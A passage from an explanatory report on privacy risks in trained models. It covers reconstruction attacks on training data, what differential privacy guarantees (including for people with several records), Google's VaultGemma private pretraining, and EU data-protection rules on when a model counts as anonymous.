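where the sum runs over the known records z′, and θ stands for the published parameters. For a broad family of these models, the attacker can solve this equation exactly. It makes no difference whether the model has overfitted its data.

Neural networks have no such formula. The attacker instead adds one substitute picture at a time to the known records, trains a shadow model on each version, and trains a second network to reconstruct the added picture from the shadow model's parameters. The second network then reconstructs the missing picture from the real model's parameters.

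Balle and colleagues tested this on classifiers, which don't output pictures in normal use, with 1,000 handwritten digits and 1,000 CIFAR-10 photographs as targets. The reconstructions had an average squared error per pixel value of 0.0089 for the digits and 0.0049 for the photographs. The nearest pictures the attacker already had gave errors of 0.0232 and 0.0291, so the reconstructions contained information specific to the target. When the attacker had access to the model's raw scores instead of its parameters, the errors were 0.0110 and 0.0198, still lower than those of the nearest pictures.

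The attack relies heavily on knowing the random parameters from which training started. When the attacker did not know them, the errors rose to 0.0695 and 0.0931, and training 500 shadow models per substitute digit did not help. An attacker would know the starting parameters if the developer had fine-tuned a public model. The CIFAR-10 results are also limited because the classifiers were small and only about 40% accurate. Balle and colleagues accept that their attacker is unrealistic, but a defence that works against an attacker who knows every other record will also work against one who knows less.

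### What differential privacy guarantees

Differential privacy is a property of the training method, not of one finished model. Let M be a training method that involves some randomness. It is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record and any set E of possible results,

P[M(D) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε · P[M(D′) ∈ E] + δ

Differential privacy limits how much one person's record can change the probability that training produces any given kind of model. With a small ε, that probability is nearly the same with or without the record, while δ allows a small chance of exceeding the limit. The usual method, DP-SGD, caps the size of each example's gradient and adds random noise at every training step.

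If ε = 1 and δ = 0, no result is more than e ≈ 2.72 times as likely with the record as without it. Suppose an attacker thinks there is a 50% chance that a person's record was used, which is odds of 1 to 1. Anything the attacker learns from the model can raise those odds to at most 2.72 to 1, which is a probability of 2.72 / 3.72, or about 73%.

The same limit applies to guessing what a record contains. Suppose a secret is equally likely to be any of a million numbers. If the record were missing from the training data, an attacker would guess the number correctly one time in a million. Including the record can multiply this chance by at most 2.72, to about 2.7 in a million. Balle and colleagues prove more generally that if the best guess without the model succeeds with probability κ, no attack on the model succeeds with probability above κe^ε.

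This helps to explain why a weak guarantee may stop reconstruction but not membership inference. With ε = 10, the multiplier is about 22,000. An attacker who thought membership was 50% likely could become more than 99.99% sure of it, and the one-in-a-million guess could succeed about 2% of the time. But the chance of guessing a whole photograph is so small that it stays negligible even when multiplied by 22,000. In Balle and colleagues' tests on digits, training with even large values of ε defeated the reconstruction attack with almost no loss of model accuracy. With strong privacy, the attack produced realistic but incorrect digits.

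The definition also limits LiRA's true-positive rate, which can be at most e^ε times its false-positive rate if δ is 0. With ε = 1 and 0.1% false positives, LiRA could detect any record at most 0.27% of the time. Auditors can also use this limit to test a claimed ε. A detection rate of 99.9% at 0.1% false positives, as for the most exposed CIFAR-10 photograph, would disprove any claim that the training method had an ε below about 6.9 with δ = 0.

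Differential privacy does not stop an attacker from inferring what they could have inferred without the person's record, such as an email address guessed from an employer's usual format.

DP-SGD can work well in practice even when its provable guarantee is meaningless. Aerni and colleagues tuned one version to reach 91% accuracy on CIFAR-10, with so little noise that the provable ε was above 10⁸. Even so, the attack detected at least 5.5 times as many canaries under every other defence with similar accuracy. Aerni and colleagues suggest that developers treat DP-SGD tuned this way as an ordinary defence, without a meaningful proof of privacy.

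### When one person has several records

The guarantee covers datasets that differ in one record. If a person has k records, removing each one can change the probability of a result by a factor of up to e^ε. For δ = 0, removing all k can change it by a factor of up to e^(kε). The table shows the effect when ε = 1.

| Records about the person | Highest belief in membership, starting from 50% | Highest success rate of a one-in-a-million guess |
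|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 2.7 in a million |
| 2 | 88% | 7.4 in a million |
| 5 | 99.3% | 148 in a million |
| 10 | 99.995% | 2.2% |
| 14 | Over 99.999% | No limit |

These are upper limits, and the real leakage may be far lower. But if 14 records contain the same number, the guarantee no longer rules out an attacker recovering it every time.

A developer can avoid this by treating all of a person's records as one unit and capping their combined influence. A hospital can do so if it knows which records belong to which patient. This is much harder with web text, where a person's phone number may appear on pages that many other people wrote.

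### VaultGemma

*VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google language model with 1 billion parameters that was trained with differential privacy throughout pretraining. Many developers apply differential privacy only when they fine-tune a model, which leaves everything the model memorised during pretraining unprotected. The training text was the same 13 trillion tokens used for an earlier model, Gemma 2 27B. The team averaged over about 518,000 examples at each of 100,000 training steps to keep the effect of the noise that differential privacy adds manageable.

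The guarantee is ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. Ignoring δ, an attacker's belief that one sequence was in the data could rise from 50% to at most about 88%. At about one in nine billion, δ is negligible for an attacker targeting one chosen sequence, but it matters more across the dataset's roughly 13 billion sequences. A program that published each sequence with probability δ would still satisfy the definition, and it would publish one or two sequences on average, although DP-SGD does not fail in that way.

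The guarantee applies to individual sequences, which don't correspond to people or even to documents. The software packs several short documents into one sequence and splits long ones across several. It could also sample the same document up to seven times, though for most sources it did so fewer than three times. Each copy counts separately under the guarantee. For a document repeated seven times, the multiplier grows to e¹⁴, or about 1.2 million, so the guarantee no longer limits an attacker's success at a guess that would otherwise have a one-in-a-million chance of being right. The same applies to a phone number that appears in seven unrelated sequences.

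VaultGemma did much better in tests than this worst case would suggest. The team gave it 50-token prefixes from about a million training samples and found no exact or approximate copies of the next 50 tokens. Every version of Gemma trained without differential privacy had produced some. The test covers verbatim copying, so it doesn't show how well LiRA would work on it.

This protection came with a large loss of ability. The table gives scores on three standard tests, with GPT-2, released in 2019, for comparison.

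| Test | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-E, school science questions | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| HellaSwag, choosing a sensible ending | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| TriviaQA, general knowledge | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

Sinha and colleagues conclude that private training now produces models about as useful as ordinary models from roughly five years earlier. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) reports that VaultGemma also makes more factual errors than Gemma 3 1B. Its average factual accuracy was 43.2% on questions about AI, compared with 51.9% for Gemma 3 1B, and 39.5% on science, compared with 50.4%. Differential privacy may not explain the whole gap, because VaultGemma also used the older Gemma 2 design and training recipe. A Gemma 2 model of the same size, trained without differential privacy, would be a fairer comparison.

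### When European law treats a model as anonymous

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to personal data but not to anonymous data, so developers have a strong reason to claim that a trained model is anonymous. In September 2024, Ireland's data protection authority asked the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which coordinates the national authorities, when such a claim is justified. The board answered that December in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects*.

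According to the opinion, a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous, and authorities must assess each case. A model counts as anonymous only if there is an insignificant likelihood that someone could extract personal data about the people in the training data directly from the model, or obtain such data through queries, intentionally or not. Authorities must consider all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use to get the data. They review the developer's documentation, which may cover how the developer limited the personal data it collected and how well the model resists current attacks.

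If a model is anonymous and its operation involves no personal data, the board considers that the GDPR does not apply to that operation, even if the developer broke the law in training the model. If the model still contains personal data, a company that deploys another developer's model should check whether that developer obtained the data lawfully.

The opinion does not quantify "insignificant", and the experiments suggest that the choice of measurement could decide a case. An average detection rate of 4% might look acceptable to an authority that does not know one record is detected 99.9% of the time. The outcome could also depend on whether inferring membership counts as extraction. Hayes and colleagues could identify training texts that nobody could practically extract, and if the training data covers only patients with one disease, membership alone reveals a diagnosis. Mondaq's *Unwrapping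 the EDPB's guidance on AI models and data protection* interprets the extraction test as covering membership inference and model inversion. A differential privacy guarantee would be good evidence whether or not membership counts, but authorities would have to check whether it protects a person or only a sequence.

Whether data is anonymous under EU law has since come to depend more on who holds it. On 4 September 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in *EDPS v SRB*, a case about comments that an EU agency had passed to a consultancy under codes instead of names. The European Data Protection Board took the ruling into account in its draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation*, adopted on 7 July 2026. As the law firm Sidley explains in *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026), the same dataset can now be personal data for one organisation and anonymous for another, depending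 on what each can realistically do with it.

For models, this could mean that a developer who still has the training data, and can use it to prompt the model and confirm the answers, is in a different legal position from a customer who can only send queries. Neither the ruling nor the opinion settles that question. The draft would replace guidance from 2014. Its wording may still change, since the public can comment on it until 30 October 2026, according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on anonymisation* (2026).
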